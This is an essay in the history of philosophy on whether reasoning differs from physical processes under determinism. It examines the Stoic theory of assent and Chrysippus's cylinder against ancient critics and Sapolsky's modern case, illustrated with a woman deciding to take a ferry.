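# Whether acts of reason differ from ordinary physical processes if character and choice are determined

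## Assent, character and determinism

An act of reason is a judgment, inference or decision that someone makes for a reason, as when a driver brakes because the light is red or a shopper works out that eight euros won't cover the bill. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether these acts differ in any deep way from other natural events. The disagreement is sharpest if a person's character and circumstances fix everything the person accepts and does. Critics of the distinction argue that accepting a claim is then one more natural process, like fire heating a pot.

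The Stoics developed this assumption into a full theory. Zeno of Citium (334–262 BCE) founded Stoicism, a Greek and later Roman school, and its third head, Chrysippus (about 280–206 BCE), gave the theory its classic form. No complete book by an early Stoic survives, so historians reconstruct the doctrine from later writers. Some of those writers were hostile, so the wording of a given claim may be an opponent's. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, calls the Stoic theory the first on record that is clearly compatibilist, meaning that it holds that determinism leaves room for the kind of agency in question.

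### From impression to action

Anna has to be on the other side of the river by noon. Over breakfast she hears on the radio that the bridge is closed. She knows that if the bridge is closed, she must take the ferry, so she concludes that she must take it, puts on her coat and sets off for the landing. Meanwhile, rain falls outside and her breakfast digests.

The Stoics would begin with an impression (*phantasia*), the way something appears to a mind, as when it appears to Anna that the bridge is closed. Zeno compared an impression to the mark of a signet ring in wax. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, Chrysippus found this too crude, since it is unclear what sort of dent a sound would leave, and spoke of an alteration of the mind instead. Human impressions can have the structure of a sentence, as Anna's does, and their content is then true or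 false, which a stomach ache can't be.

A person who has an impression believes it only once they accept it, a step the Stoics called assent. If Anna suspects that the station is repeating yesterday's news, she can have the thought that the bridge is closed without accepting it. She can give her assent, refuse it or withhold it.

Once Anna has accepted that the bridge is closed, she has a second impression, that she must take the ferry. Assenting to an impression about what to do produces an impulse (*hormê*), the movement of the mind that sets off an action. The Stoics meant "movement" literally, since they took the mind to be a body, a warm breath that runs through the limbs. If nothing outside gets in the way, the impulse leads to the action, as Vogt explains in *The Agency of the World*, and Anna reaches for her coat.

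Assent can be quick. O'Keefe gives the example of a man who hears an insult and immediately throws a punch. The man has assented to the impression that someone has wronged him and that hitting back would be good. But the Stoics did not count every mental reaction as assent. A racing heart when a truck bears down is involuntary, and so is any small jolt Anna feels at the news.

The sequence describes how a person accepts an impression, whereas Anna moves from two claims she accepts to a third. It leaves open what makes this a case of drawing a conclusion rather than just having one thought after two others.

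The Stoics did not separate the mental from the physical, as a modern reader probably would by calling Anna's conclusion mental and her digestion physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Greek concept of soul covered whatever animates a living thing, including breathing and digestion. The Stoics also held that thinking is something a body does.

### What determinism is

Let H be the complete state of the world at some earlier time, say one instant in the year 1900. Let L be the laws of nature, and let P be any truth about a later time. Determinism is the thesis that, for every such P, H and L together entail P. In symbols, with the box for "necessarily":

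□((H ∧ L) → P)

H and L cannot both be true while P is false. This does not make P itself necessary, since P might have been false had the world been different in 1900.

The wording follows *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (Van Inwagen, 1975), which also puts two conditions on what may count as a "state". First, a description of the world at one instant must not logically imply anything about other instants. Otherwise one could include "and Anna will conclude at nine o'clock that she must take the ferry" in the description of 1900, and determinism would be trivially true. Second, any observable change, such as a man raising his hand, must involve some change of state, so that the notion stays tied to what people can observe.

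P could be any statement about nine o'clock on Anna's morning, such as "Anna concludes that she must take the ferry", "rain is falling on Anna's street", or "Anna's stomach is breaking down a slice of bread". If determinism is true, H and L entail all of these in the same sense, because the definition makes no exception for minds.

Holding that thoughts are not physical would not be enough to rescue the conclusion. H is complete, so it includes whatever minds consist of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) allows for worlds in which nonphysical minds obey deterministic laws. Van Inwagen's own version is narrower. He speaks of the physical world and of "laws of physics", and he deliberately leaves out any laws about the voluntary behavior of rational agents because he thinks a determinism based on those might be compatible with free will. This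 makes no difference for the rain but could matter for Anna, since a psychological law about people who accept her two premises would at least mention her reasons, and a law about chemical bonds would not. L, as defined above, includes both kinds of law.

Anna's conclusion has causes in her kitchen, but no short list of causes guarantees its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains. Anna hears the news and knows about the ferry, but before she reaches her conclusion the phone might ring with word that the bridge has reopened, or a tree might fall through the roof. The list of things that must not happen is endless, and only a complete description of the world rules them all out.

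The same entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer. The immediate causes of his act are that he is thirsty and the game is on. These look like his reasons, while the state of the world in 1900 does not. Anna's case is similar. The recent causes of her conclusion include the news and what she knows about the ferry, but the causes from a century earlier involve only things like the weather and people who never heard of her. Both accounts can be true of one conclusion. Much of the dispute about determinism and reason is over whether the second account undermines the first.

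Even if determinism is true, it may be impossible to predict what Anna will conclude, because a deterministic world can be far too complicated for anyone inside it to calculate. Nobody knows that determinism is true. Some people think quantum physics has refuted it, but that remains controversial. The arguments about Anna therefore consider what would follow if determinism were true.

### Fatalism and compulsion

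Critics used the "lazy argument" to charge the Stoics with fatalism, the view that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. They would argue that Anna is either fated from eternity to be across the river by noon or fated not to be. Either way, she can't change anything now, so she has no reason to try.

Chrysippus answered that some outcomes are "co-fated" with the actions that bring them about. If fate has Anna crossing the river, it has her walking to the landing and crossing by ferry, and it is still true that if she had stayed at the table she would not have crossed. His own comparison, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, is with wrestling: even if it is settled that a man will wrestle, he won't do so with or without an opponent. (Chrysippus did allow that a few things come regardless. Mortals die.)

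The same answer applies one step earlier, to how Anna reached her conclusion. Determinism does not mean that she would have reached it whatever she had heard. If the radio had reported that the bridge was open, she would presumably have concluded something else. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, widely accept this reply, and they seem right to do so. But it shows only that her thinking affects what happens next, which is also true of rain, since the street would be dry without it.

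Zeno and Chrysippus reportedly compared a human being to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along or be dragged but ends up in the same place either way. This sounds like fatalism, but O'Keefe argues that Chrysippus meant only that resisting fate is impossible, since a fatalist reading would have conceded the lazy argument to his critics. O'Keefe's reading is probably correct, though it rests more on the coherence of the rest of the doctrine than on the passage itself.

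When an outside force compels someone to move, that person contributes nothing to the movement. Aristotle's example is a sea voyager whom the wind blows off course or kidnappers carry away. If two men picked Anna up and put her on the ferry, she would be on board without having assented to anything. When she walks aboard because she thinks she must, her assent is one of the causes. If determinism is true, both events are determined, so determinism cannot be what makes the first a case of force. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* lists "confusing causation with compulsion" among the mistakes that philosophers used to find in arguments against compatibilism. Seneca, a Roman Stoic, drew a similar distinction between a man who cannot do otherwise because someone is forcing him and one who cannot do otherwise because he cannot help wanting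 to do what he does.

### What character adds

A deterministic world need not contain anyone with a character; it could consist only of dust moving under gravity. A theory of determined character adds a claim about how the past fixes what people do: prior causes produce a person's settled makeup, which, together with the circumstances, fixes what that person accepts and does.

Suppose Anna's neighbor Ben hears the same announcement. He also has to cross and knows about the ferry. But Ben has caught this radio station in errors before and trusts it very little, so he withholds assent and walks down to look at the bridge. Anna and Ben had the same impression but responded differently because of what each of them is like.

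Chrysippus put this at the center of his account. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), a Roman miscellany of the second century CE, reports him as holding that minds are subject to fate "only according to their individuality and quality". A mind that nature has made sound gets past the pressures of fate with little difficulty. A rough and untaught one falls into error even when the pressure is slight or absent. (Chrysippus compared this to a cylinder, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its shape.)

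In *De Fato* (1942 translation), Cicero accepted Chrysippus's modest claim that birth and climate incline people one way or another, but rejected the larger claim that natural causes also fix their wills and desires. The thin air of Athens supposedly sharpens the wits, and the heavy air of Thebes supposedly makes people sturdy, but the air of Athens does not determine whether a student goes to hear Zeno or Theophrastus. People can also overcome their inclinations. The philosopher Stilpo was by nature fond of drink and women, but he trained himself so thoroughly that nobody ever saw a trace of either weakness. Cicero argued that natural causes may produce such faults, but getting rid of them takes will, effort and training. If natural causes fixed people's wills and desires as well, nothing would be in their power.

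This is a good objection to the idea that inborn temperament settles everything. It does less damage to the Stoics on Vogt's reading, in which a person's whole state of mind at the time determines their assent, and that state reflects their earlier thinking. Stilpo's self-discipline is then as much a part of his character as his thirst. The objection would succeed only if no causes had determined his training, and his story is not evidence of that.

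People can also worry about character without believing in determinism. Aristotle considered the argument that people cannot help what seems good to them because their character determines it, but he never formulated determinism as a general thesis.

### Stoic fate and modern laws

The definition in terms of H, L and P is modern, and it fits the Stoics only if their views are restated in modern terms. Gellius reports that Chrysippus defined fate as "an orderly series, established by nature, of all events", joined together from eternity. The English version also mentions an inevitable and fundamental "law", but that word is the translator's and shouldn't suggest anything like an equation of physics. Vogt argues that when the Stoics did speak of a law of the world, they meant a single norm for how to treat other people and everything else in the world.

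Vogt quotes the historian Michael Frede, who held that nobody in antiquity had the notion of a body of laws governing all objects, whatever their kind. Ancient philosophers mostly explained what a thing does by what sort of thing it is. The Stoics ranked natural things by how they move, from stones up to human beings, and held that a divine reason, itself a body, runs through all of them and makes each what it is.

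So the natures of things play the role that L plays in the modern definition. For the Stoics, Anna's conclusion comes from her reason, which is literally a portion of the world's reason. In the modern view, it follows from laws that may apply in the same way to Anna and to raindrops, which makes it easier to treat the two alike. Ancient critics, however, did so without appealing to laws.

In *What Is Determinism?*, Steward (2021) proposes a definition closer to the Stoic chain of causes. She grants that the entailment definition is standard but argues for dropping it, because entailment is a logical relation between statements, while people worry about a constraint in the world. She would define determinism as the thesis that all the facts about one time naturally necessitate every fact about what happens later, with no mention of laws. Whether a conclusion is determined can differ between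 the two definitions if, as some philosophers think, the laws of nature are just the neatest summary of everything that ever happens. H and L could then entail Anna's conclusion even though nothing in 1900 necessitated it. The entailment definition has the advantage of being exact about what follows from what, and both definitions cover Anna's conclusion as well as the rain and the digestion.

Vogt and O'Keefe disagree about the Stoics less than they seem to. O'Keefe ascribes to them the view that everything has sufficient causes for happening exactly as it does. Vogt says they never faced the problem of free will and determinism, but the problem she has in mind involves a free will and laws of physics. In her view, the hard puzzle for the Stoics was how norms of reasoning, such as the norm against rash assent, fit into a world of moving bodies. Anna can reason carelessly, but the idea of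 carelessness doesn't apply to how rain falls.

### Reason, freedom and blame

One can ask whether Anna's conclusion is an act of reason, whether it is free, and whether she deserves praise or blame for it. Ancient writers often approached these questions together by asking what is "up to us" (*eph' hêmin*), and the schools disagreed about whether an act is up to us only if we have the power to do the opposite.

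The Stoics held that the wise person and the fool both act by assent and are equally responsible for what they do, but that only the wise person is free, because desires at odds with a rational nature dominate the fool. A fool's assent can therefore be a bad exercise of reason that deserves blame but is not free. Modern writers separate freedom from responsibility on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism notes that a person could consistently believe that free will is compatible with determinism and that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything.

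Whether something is an act of reason does not settle whether someone can be blamed for it. Anna's inference is a very clear case of reasoning, yet nobody would praise or blame her for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Aristotle describes the opposite case, in which a man willingly gets drunk, drives, fails to notice a stop sign and injures someone. He has no reason for failing to notice the sign, but Aristotle would still hold him responsible because he got himself into that state.

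## The argument that assent is on a level with digestion and rain

If determinism is true, Anna's conclusion that she must take the ferry has something in common with the rain on her street and the bread in her stomach. Given the past and the laws of nature, none of the three could have turned out differently. Critics of the Stoics thought that determinism also removes whatever else might have set her conclusion apart. Their objection can be called the parity argument, and a full version of it has four premises:

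1. The past and the laws of nature fix every assent.
2. The past and the laws of nature fix every case of digestion and every fall of rain.
3. If the past and the laws fix an event, then causes that operate without regard to anyone's reasons fully account for it.
4. Apart from reasons, assent differs from digestion and rain only in how complex it is and where it happens, and neither difference is metaphysically important.

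Therefore assent does not differ from digestion or rain in any metaphysically important way.

No ancient author laid the argument out like this. Its premises combine what the critics said with what they needed to reach their conclusion. A difference is "metaphysically important" if it concerns what sort of event something is or how it comes about. Anna cares more about catching the ferry than about digesting her toast, but that isn't a difference of this kind.

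Premises (1) and (2) just apply determinism to particular cases, so anyone who accepts determinism has to grant both. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, notes that counterexamples are hard to find, because a Stoic can always answer that some causes are still unknown.

Premises (1) and (2) don't yield the conclusion by themselves, because things that share one feature can differ in others. In a deterministic world, the past determined both the announcement Anna heard on the radio and the static she heard while looking for the station, but only the announcement could be false. If being determined removed every important difference between things, there would be no important difference between rain and digestion, or between Anna alive and Anna dead. The argument therefore depends on premises (3) and (4).

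Premise (3) is appealing because the state of the world in 1900 already guaranteed Anna's conclusion without containing any of her reasons, so her reasons can seem unnecessary to explain it. But a guarantee that something will happen may not explain everything about it. The same state also guaranteed that she would reach her conclusion through the news and what she knew about the ferry. If a friend asks why she didn't wait for the bridge to reopen, the weather in 1900 is a useless answer. A defender of premise (3) will say that it is useless only to people who can't calculate her conclusion from the state of the world in 1900.

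Premise (4) is right about complexity and location taken by themselves. A hurricane is more complicated than the thought that a light is red, and Anna's digestion happens inside her just as her thinking does. The critics benefit from having both comparisons because saying that assent comes from within distinguishes it from rain but not from digestion.

The word "only" in premise (4) is harder to defend. Anna's conclusion is about the ferry and can be true or false, while her digestion isn't about anything. That doesn't look like a difference in complexity or place, so a critic would have to show either that it reduces to one of these or that it doesn't matter.

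### Necessity, causes and standards

Whether the argument's conclusion is true depends on what sort of difference counts as important. One candidate is a difference in necessity. Assent would differ from rain in this way if, given the same past and laws, Anna could have failed to reach her conclusion but the rain could not have failed to fall. If determinism is true, there is no such difference, as premises (1) and (2) alone show. The argument's conclusion is then true, but it means only that assent is as determined as rain, which the Stoics themselves had said.

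Acts of reason may also differ from ordinary physical processes in the kind of cause or explanation they have. Anna concluded that she must take the ferry because the bridge was closed and the ferry was the only other way across. These are her grounds for the conclusion, whereas clouds have no grounds for raining. To deny this difference, a critic needs premise (3).

Assent may also differ from rain in the standards that apply to it. If the station was repeating yesterday's news, Anna's belief about the bridge is mistaken, and if she had reason to suspect this and ignored it, she was also careless. Rain that falls in the dry season isn't mistaken. Digestion is somewhere in between, since a stomach can work badly but can't be mistaken about what it digests. To show that assent and rain are alike in this respect too, the critic must add a premise to the four, for example that a standard applies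 only to events that could have gone either way. The closest ancient argument is Epicurus's charge that determinists refute themselves, which starts from the practice of arguing rather than from a comparison with fire or stones.

Even if assent is as necessary as digestion and rain, it takes further argument to show that it has the same kind of cause or is subject to the same standards. This step is easy to miss, and it matters in reading the ancient critics because some of them thought that things could not differ in one of these respects without differing in the others.

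### Fire, stones and animals in Alexander

Alexander of Aphrodisias wrote *On Fate* between 197 and 211 CE, probably soon after he was appointed to the state-endowed chair of Aristotelian philosophy in Athens, and dedicated it to the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla. He never names his opponents. In *Alessandro d’Afrodisia (Tito Aurelio Alessandro), Il Destino*, a review of an Italian edition, Magrin (2011) says historians largely agree that the Stoics were at least his main opponents.

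In chapter 13 of his treatise on fate (*Traité du destin* in an 1870 French translation), Alexander reports his opponents' theory that different things have different natures, and that what a thing does follows from its own nature. In the given circumstances, a stone, a fire or an animal could not do anything else, though nobody is forcing it. A stone dropped from a height must fall if nothing is in the way, because its weight is in itself and outside causes merely contribute. Animals naturally move by impulse. Fate thus brings about some movements through stones and others through animals, but Alexander's opponents said that only the animals' movements are up to the things that make them.

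In chapter 14 Alexander asks why his opponents say that an animal's movement is up to the animal. According to him, they reason that the movement would not have come about through anything else, or through the animal without assent and impulse. But what fire does would not have come about through anything else either, or through fire without its heat, so heating should be up to fire. Alexander adds that he isn't quarreling over words. He thinks his opponents believe they have given animals something more than fire has, when they have only given them the phrase "up to."

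He is right that in each case a thing produces an effect through some feature of its own, and that the effect would not have occurred without that feature. The feature is heat for fire, weight for a stone, and either assent or stomach acid for Anna. Because all these cases share this pattern, a defender of the Stoics has to explain what is special about assent, as Chrysippus tried to do with his cylinder. But the shared pattern doesn't show that it makes no difference which feature is at work. A court ruling and a fistfight can each end a quarrel that nothing else would have ended, but they end it in different ways.

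Alexander agreed that the feature matters. He distinguished what is voluntary, which comes from unforced assent, from what is up to someone, which comes with assent determined by reason and judgment. Animals act voluntarily, but only human beings have actions that are up to them. He therefore didn't believe that human assent is on a level with heating, but he thought it would be if his opponents were right, and he took that as a reason to reject their theory.

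To get this result, he needs a difference in necessity and a link between it and reason. He links them in the same chapter by saying that to be rational is simply to be the origin of one's actions, and that reason amounts to the power to act or abstain. If he is right, a theory that removes this power also removes reason. But if reasoning is distinct from the power to do the opposite, chapter 14 shows only that Anna's assent and the fire's heating are equally necessary, and leaves open whether Anna is reasoning.

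Alexander may also have misdescribed the theory. He says his opponents grant assent to all animals, but on O'Keefe's account the Stoics thought that a hungry dog sees meat, has an impulse and runs to it, and that only humans take the extra step of assent. Magrin notes that scholars have often found chapter 13 unfair. But she agrees with the edition's introduction that Alexander has a strong point about ordinary usage, since people don't normally call something "in their power" merely because fate works through them. This seems true, but it is about the phrase "in our power", so someone could accept it and still hold that Anna drew an inference.

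Hildebrandt finds an ambiguity in Alexander's treatment of necessity. In chapter 9, Alexander tries to show that some things are contingent, or could have been otherwise. People can turn their necks or not, and water can be hot or cold, whereas fire can't be cold. In this Aristotelian sense, a feature is contingent if the nature of the thing doesn't settle it. The Stoics denied contingency in another sense, in which a thing is contingent only if past and present causes don't settle it. Hildebrandt's example is the temperature of the Mediterranean. The nature of the sea leaves it open, but earlier causes may still fix it.

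A compatibilist can't set assent apart from physical processes in general by calling it contingent in the Aristotelian sense. Anna's conclusion that she must take the ferry does differ from fire's heating, because heating is part of what it is to be fire, while nothing in her human nature requires her to reach that conclusion. But the temperature of a glass of water, Alexander's own example, is contingent in the same sense, so this doesn't distinguish her conclusion from physical processes such as the weather.

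### Nemesius on where impulses come from

Nemesius, apparently a bishop of Emesa in Syria in the late fourth century, applied the objection one step earlier, to the impulse. Torrijos-Castrillejo (2025), in *Nemesius of Emesa on Fate*, works through chapter 35 of Nemesius's *On the Nature of Man*. Nemesius reports Stoics who held that an action is up to us if an impulse inside us brings it about and nothing outside prevents it. Anna's walk to the landing meets both conditions.

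Nemesius replies that her impulse has causes too. The Stoics held that identical causes must always have the same results. If fate produces Anna's impulse and the judgment behind it, then her walk is not up to her. If the same causes could be present without producing the impulse, then the Stoics are wrong about fate. He concludes that on their theory a human being is no more the master of his acts than anything else whose inner impulse arises from certain causes.

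He also argued that living things would then always act in the same way, and that experience shows they don't. This argument is weak because nobody ever observes identical causes twice. If the same announcement were made next week, Anna would remember this week's. The Stoics did expect a complete repetition in a later cycle of the world, where Socrates and Plato would live again among the same friends and everyone would do exactly the same things. Torrijos-Castrillejo notes that Nemesius describes this doctrine without criticizing it separately.

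The argument about impulses is better. It shows that an impulse between the outside world and the deed is not enough to make an action up to us. But Nemesius, like Alexander, needs a difference in necessity, because he assumes that whatever is up to us must by its nature be able to produce either of two effects. The Stoics rejected that assumption. They also said that an impulse can arise in more than one way. A dog's impulse comes from the sight of meat, and Anna's comes from an impression that she has considered and accepted. Both impulses fit the description "arising from certain causes". Torrijos-Castrillejo comments that Nemesius, who saw a deep gap between animal and human action, would have found the Stoic account too physicalist, and this is probably the deeper disagreement. Magrin explains that for the Stoics causes are always bodies, as when a knife causes flesh to be cut. They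 counted Anna's mind, her stomach and the raincloud as bodies, so they couldn't say that her mind is a nonphysical cause.

### Plotinus and the fire

Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism, calls causelessness "quite inadmissible" in *Fate*, the first treatise of his third *Ennead*. He says a soul that moved without any cause would be under an even sterner compulsion than one subject to fate, because its own random movements would control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that elsewhere he agrees with the Stoics that control does not require the power to do otherwise. He considers a person free if they know what is best and therefore can't choose anything worse.

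In chapter 7 he turns to the theory that a single principle links all things in a chain. Earlier causes would determine all our ideas, and our ideas would determine what we do, so that "personal action becomes a mere word". One could still say that people act, but only in the sense that lunatics and infants driven by blind impulse act, and "why, even fire acts". Anything that slavishly follows the plan of its being acts in this sense.

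Plotinus begins with cases in which there is a mind but little or no reasoning, then turns to fire, which has no mind. If the theory does put adults on a level with infants, adults' reasoning has already ceased to matter, and fire only makes this vivid. But in his own description of the chain, ideas come between the earlier causes and what a person does, while no ideas come between fire and the warming of a pot. He needs a reason for treating this difference as unimportant.

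His reason is that the ideas only pass on what they received. He thinks a mind is the source of its acts only if it is "a first-hand Cause", and he went on to argue that the soul is bodiless and can be one. So he needs a difference in kind between causes that start something and causes that transmit it. That is a stronger requirement than having reasons among the causes of an act. Anna's premises might really have led her to her conclusion even though she got them from the radio and from years of living by the river. Someone who rejects the requirement can accept everything else Plotinus says about the chain without accepting his comparison with fire.

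He made the same complaint against the atomists and the astrologers as against the Stoics. He asked the atomists what movement of atoms could compel one man to study geometry and another astronomy. He granted the astrologers that place and climate make constitutions warmer or colder, but protested that we would be mere "stones set rolling" if the stars controlled the rest.

The comparison in chapter 4 matters more for the parity argument, because it answers a objection that a Stoic would probably make to premise (3). Stoic fate is the work of a divine reason, so the causes of Anna's conclusion do operate with regard to reasons. Plotinus considers the similar view that one soul permeates the universe and causes everything in it. He says our decisions would then be the reasoning of something outside ourselves, and we would be no more agents than our feet are when we kick. Having a reason behind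 everything she thought would not help Anna, because the reason would not be hers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics replied that human beings move themselves and that god also moves them through fate. The reply needs some account of how both can be true, but Plotinus's comparison with feet is a poor counterexample to it. When Anna kicks a ball, nothing seems true or false to her foot, so it has nothing to accept or reject. Her own part in going to the ferry, however, included hearing a claim and believing it. Plotinus could answer that this believing is just how the universal soul operates in her. But that assumes an act of believing can't belong both to Anna and to a larger process, which the Stoics denied.

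### Walking and being carried

Oenomaus, a Cynic philosopher of the second century CE, began from what people notice in themselves. In *Praeparatio Evangelica* (1903 translation), Eusebius quotes a long passage from *The Detection of Impostors*, Oenomaus's attack on oracles. In the passage, Oenomaus harangues Apollo and Chrysippus together. He says that Democritus had made the noblest of human faculties a slave and that Chrysippus had made it half a slave.

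Oenomaus asks how anyone knows that they exist, or that they are having a conversation. He answers that the best evidence is one's direct awareness of oneself, which Chrysippus and Apollo must rely on too. People also know through this awareness which of their acts are voluntary and which are forced. Nobody overlooks the difference between walking and being carried, or between choosing and being compelled. Oenomaus concludes that his opponents can't accept this awareness as evidence that they exist and then appeal to fate to reject it as evidence that they choose. He adds that anyone who still holds that fate ordains whatever people will deserves a strap across the ribs instead of an argument.

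The evidence is good, but it supports less than he wanted. Anna can surely tell walking aboard the ferry from being carried aboard, but the Stoics could already explain that difference by her assent. As she walks, she feels that she is doing it and that nobody is pushing her. She doesn't feel that her walk has no earlier causes. It's hard to see what that would feel like, since no one is aware of the state of the world in 1900 as a push or as the absence of one.

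Oenomaus wants to show that people can break the chain of causes, so he needs a difference in necessity, but his evidence is for a difference in cause. This evidence counts against premise (4). Walking and being carried may both be determined, and may take Anna over the same thirty meters of quay, yet the difference between them is not one of complexity or place. His threat unintentionally illustrates a similar point, since an argument and a beating can each change what a man says, but only the argument gives him a ground for saying it.

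He says that living beings constantly make fresh beginnings that cut across earlier events, and that the new beginning may come from an ass, a dog or a flea. He dares Apollo to rob even the flea of its free will. So he didn't mean to set reason apart in any case. His view would group Anna with the flea and separate both from the rain, but it doesn't explain how drawing a conclusion differs from what a flea can do.

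### Sapolsky's biological version

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, argues in *Determined* (2023) that nobody has free will. Like the Stoics, he describes a chain of causes, but his is biological rather than divine. He traces what someone did to their brain activity a moment earlier, their hormones over the preceding hours, and then back through their adolescence, childhood, time in the womb and genes to their ancestors' culture. He challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity is independent of all these causes.

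Sapolsky comes closest to the parity argument when he discusses how people change their minds. He describes how the sea slug *Aplysia* draws in its gill when touched, and how unpleasant experiences can strengthen this reflex by altering the connections between its nerve cells. He points out that human learning uses molecules closely related to the slug's. In his view, circumstances change people's minds by acting on brains that earlier circumstances built, so people do not change their minds freely.

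The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that the science in Sapolsky's book doesn't settle the philosophical question, because compatibilists deny that free will requires a neuron with no causal history. Fischer's subject is free will and responsibility, but a similar objection applies to acts of reason. Sapolsky's evidence supports premise (1), that earlier causes fix what people accept, in much more detail than any ancient critic could offer. It doesn't establish premise (3), that the causes operate without regard to reasons, or premise (4), that nothing else of importance sets assent apart.

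Suppose a friend phones Anna to say that the bridge has reopened, and she drops her plan to take the ferry. Connections between her nerve cells change, with the help of molecules the slug also has. But Anna changes her plan because of what her friend told her, whereas a shock changed the slug's reflex. If her friend had said in the same tone that the bridge would stay shut all week, she would have kept to the ferry. A defender of premise (3) would answer that different words make different sound waves, and that the waves would have had the same effect on her brain whatever the words meant.

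## Acting from one's own nature

Both the announcement and the bread came to Anna from outside, but what became of them depended partly on her. This suggests a simple reply to the parity argument: Anna produced her conclusion herself, whereas a street does nothing when rain falls on it. If an act of reason is one that comes from within the agent, determinism does not threaten it, because an event can come from within and still have earlier causes. Chrysippus gave the most famous version of this reply, which he illustrated with a rolling stone.

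Chrysippus was answering an argument that Cicero sets out in *On Fate* (printed in Latin and English by the Logic Museum). If everything happens by fate, the argument goes, then everything has an antecedent cause, including impulses and the assents and actions that go with them. If the cause of an impulse does not lie in us, then neither the impulse nor those assents and actions are in our power. Chrysippus accepted that every assent has an antecedent cause, but denied that this takes the assent out of our power.

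### The cylinder and the cone

In Cicero's report, Chrysippus says that a cylinder needs a push to start rolling, but the push does not give it its capacity to roll. Likewise, an impression stamps its form on the mind, but assent is in our power and, once prompted from outside, proceeds by its own force and nature. His other example, a cone or a spinning top (translators differ), also needs a push but then turns in a circle. The same sort of push thus produces different motions because the bodies differ. In the same way, one announcement led Anna to go to the ferry and Ben to look at the bridge.

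In Gellius's version, the cylinder is on a steep slope. The push corresponds to fate, which starts things off, and the shape corresponds to each person's will and character, which regulate what the person then plans and does. Chrysippus therefore refused to listen to wrongdoers who took refuge in fate as if it were a shrine with a right of asylum. But he also held that people of bad character are fated to do wrong. The stone's shape also has an earlier cause, since somebody must have cut it.

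The slope complicates the comparison because the cylinder speeds up on a hill due to gravity, which is neither the push nor the shape. On level ground it would soon stop. In modern physics, the cylinder needs no internal force to keep moving. Its shape explains why it rolls instead of sliding or staying put, since an equally hard push would not set a brick rolling. This is enough for Chrysippus's main point, because any explanation of the rolling has to include the shape.

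### Two kinds of cause

According to Cicero, Chrysippus distinguished causes that are "perfect and principal" from causes that are "auxiliary and proximate". A perfect cause is enough to produce its effect by itself, an auxiliary cause only helps, and a proximate cause comes immediately before the effect. When Chrysippus said that everything happens by fate through antecedent causes, he meant auxiliary and proximate ones. Even if these causes aren't in our power, it doesn't follow that our impulses aren't. That would follow only if the antecedent causes were perfect and principal.

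Šuster (2021), in *Chrysippus, Cylinder, Causation and Compatibilism*, describes the usual way of matching these terms to the example. The push and the impression are auxiliary and proximate causes, while the cylinder's shape and the person's character are perfect and principal causes. But a perfect cause should be sufficient for its effect, and neither shape nor character is. A cylinder can lie at the top of a hill for years if nothing pushes it, and Anna's character would not have led her to any conclusion about the ferry if the radio had been off.

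Görler (1987), in *'Hauptursachen' bei Chrysipp und Cicero?*, traced the trouble to a misunderstood word. *Principalis* later came to mean "main", but for Cicero it was a rare word close to *principium*, "beginning", so he probably meant "initial". His four terms then express two separate distinctions. One is between causes that suffice and causes that only help, the other between causes in place from the start and the last cause before the effect. As evidence, Görler points out that when Cicero describes the impression he contrasts only "proximate" with "principal". On this reading, character is an initial cause, a standing predisposition, and the impression is the last cause. Neither suffices without the other, and human actions have no perfect causes at all. (Other scholars think that Chrysippus did not mean the two kinds of cause to work together, and that any given effect has one or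 the other.)

The choice between these readings affects what Chrysippus could have meant by "in our power". Ferreira thinks he corrected the phrase's meaning, so that something is in our power if we are its self-sufficient cause, whether or not we are its ultimate origin. That would directly answer anyone who, like Plotinus, requires a first-hand cause. But if Görler is right, a person's character is not a self-sufficient cause, and Chrysippus can't have given this answer. Görler's account of the word is plausible, though it makes Cicero's pairing of the terms very clumsy, as Görler admits.

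The dispute makes little difference to the parity argument, because shape plays the same part in rolling as character does in assent, whatever that part is. Görler observes that the cylinder and the top are not free in how they roll and only follow their nature.

Cicero thought that Chrysippus had wanted to be an unofficial umpire between those who held that fate necessitates everything, including assent, and those who held that the mind's voluntary movements are free of fate. Cicero thought he leaned toward the second party but got into such difficulties that he supported necessity against his will. Cicero also suggested that Chrysippus and the defenders of free assent differed only in words, since both agreed that an impression comes before assent without necessitating it. This seems to overlook a real difference. Both could say that the announcement alone didn't make Anna assent, but Chrysippus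 thought that the announcement and her character together did, while his opponents thought that her assent was still open.

### Whether an impression is enough

Chrysippus argued separately that an impression is never enough by itself to cause assent. Plutarch, a Greek biographer and Platonist (c. 46–120 CE), reports the argument in his attack on the Stoics' self-contradictions (available in English on Perseus). The Stoics held that wise people may tell falsehoods to bad people by presenting them with a plausible impression, but that the wise never do harm. If an impression were a complete cause of assent, the wise would be causing false beliefs and so doing harm.

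Anyone who doubts that wise people are harmless can conclude that they sometimes do harm. A swindler could also use the argument to say that his victims gave their own assent. Ben is better evidence because he withheld his assent.

Plutarch turned the argument against fate. If a wise person's lie is not the cause of the listener's assent, then fate is not the cause of assent either, since it too works by giving people impressions. A Stoic might answer that fate is only an antecedent cause. Plutarch replied that other causes can overcome an antecedent cause, whereas Chrysippus had called fate invincible. So, he argued, either fate is a complete cause of assent and nothing is in our power, or it is only an antecedent cause and can fail. Chrysippus had written that obstacles often hinder particular things but never the universe as a whole. Plutarch objected that this was like saying a ship could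 sail unhindered while something obstructed its sails or oars.

Görler answers that Plutarch left out the other causes, which also come from fate. In Anna's case, both the announcement and her trust in the station came from fate. Neither alone would have produced her assent, but together they made it inevitable. Fate as a whole is therefore a complete cause, although no single impression is. This is a good defense of Stoic fate. It also shows why the point about impressions can't undermine premise (1) of the parity argument, that the past and the laws fix every assent. The past includes everything that made Anna trust the station.

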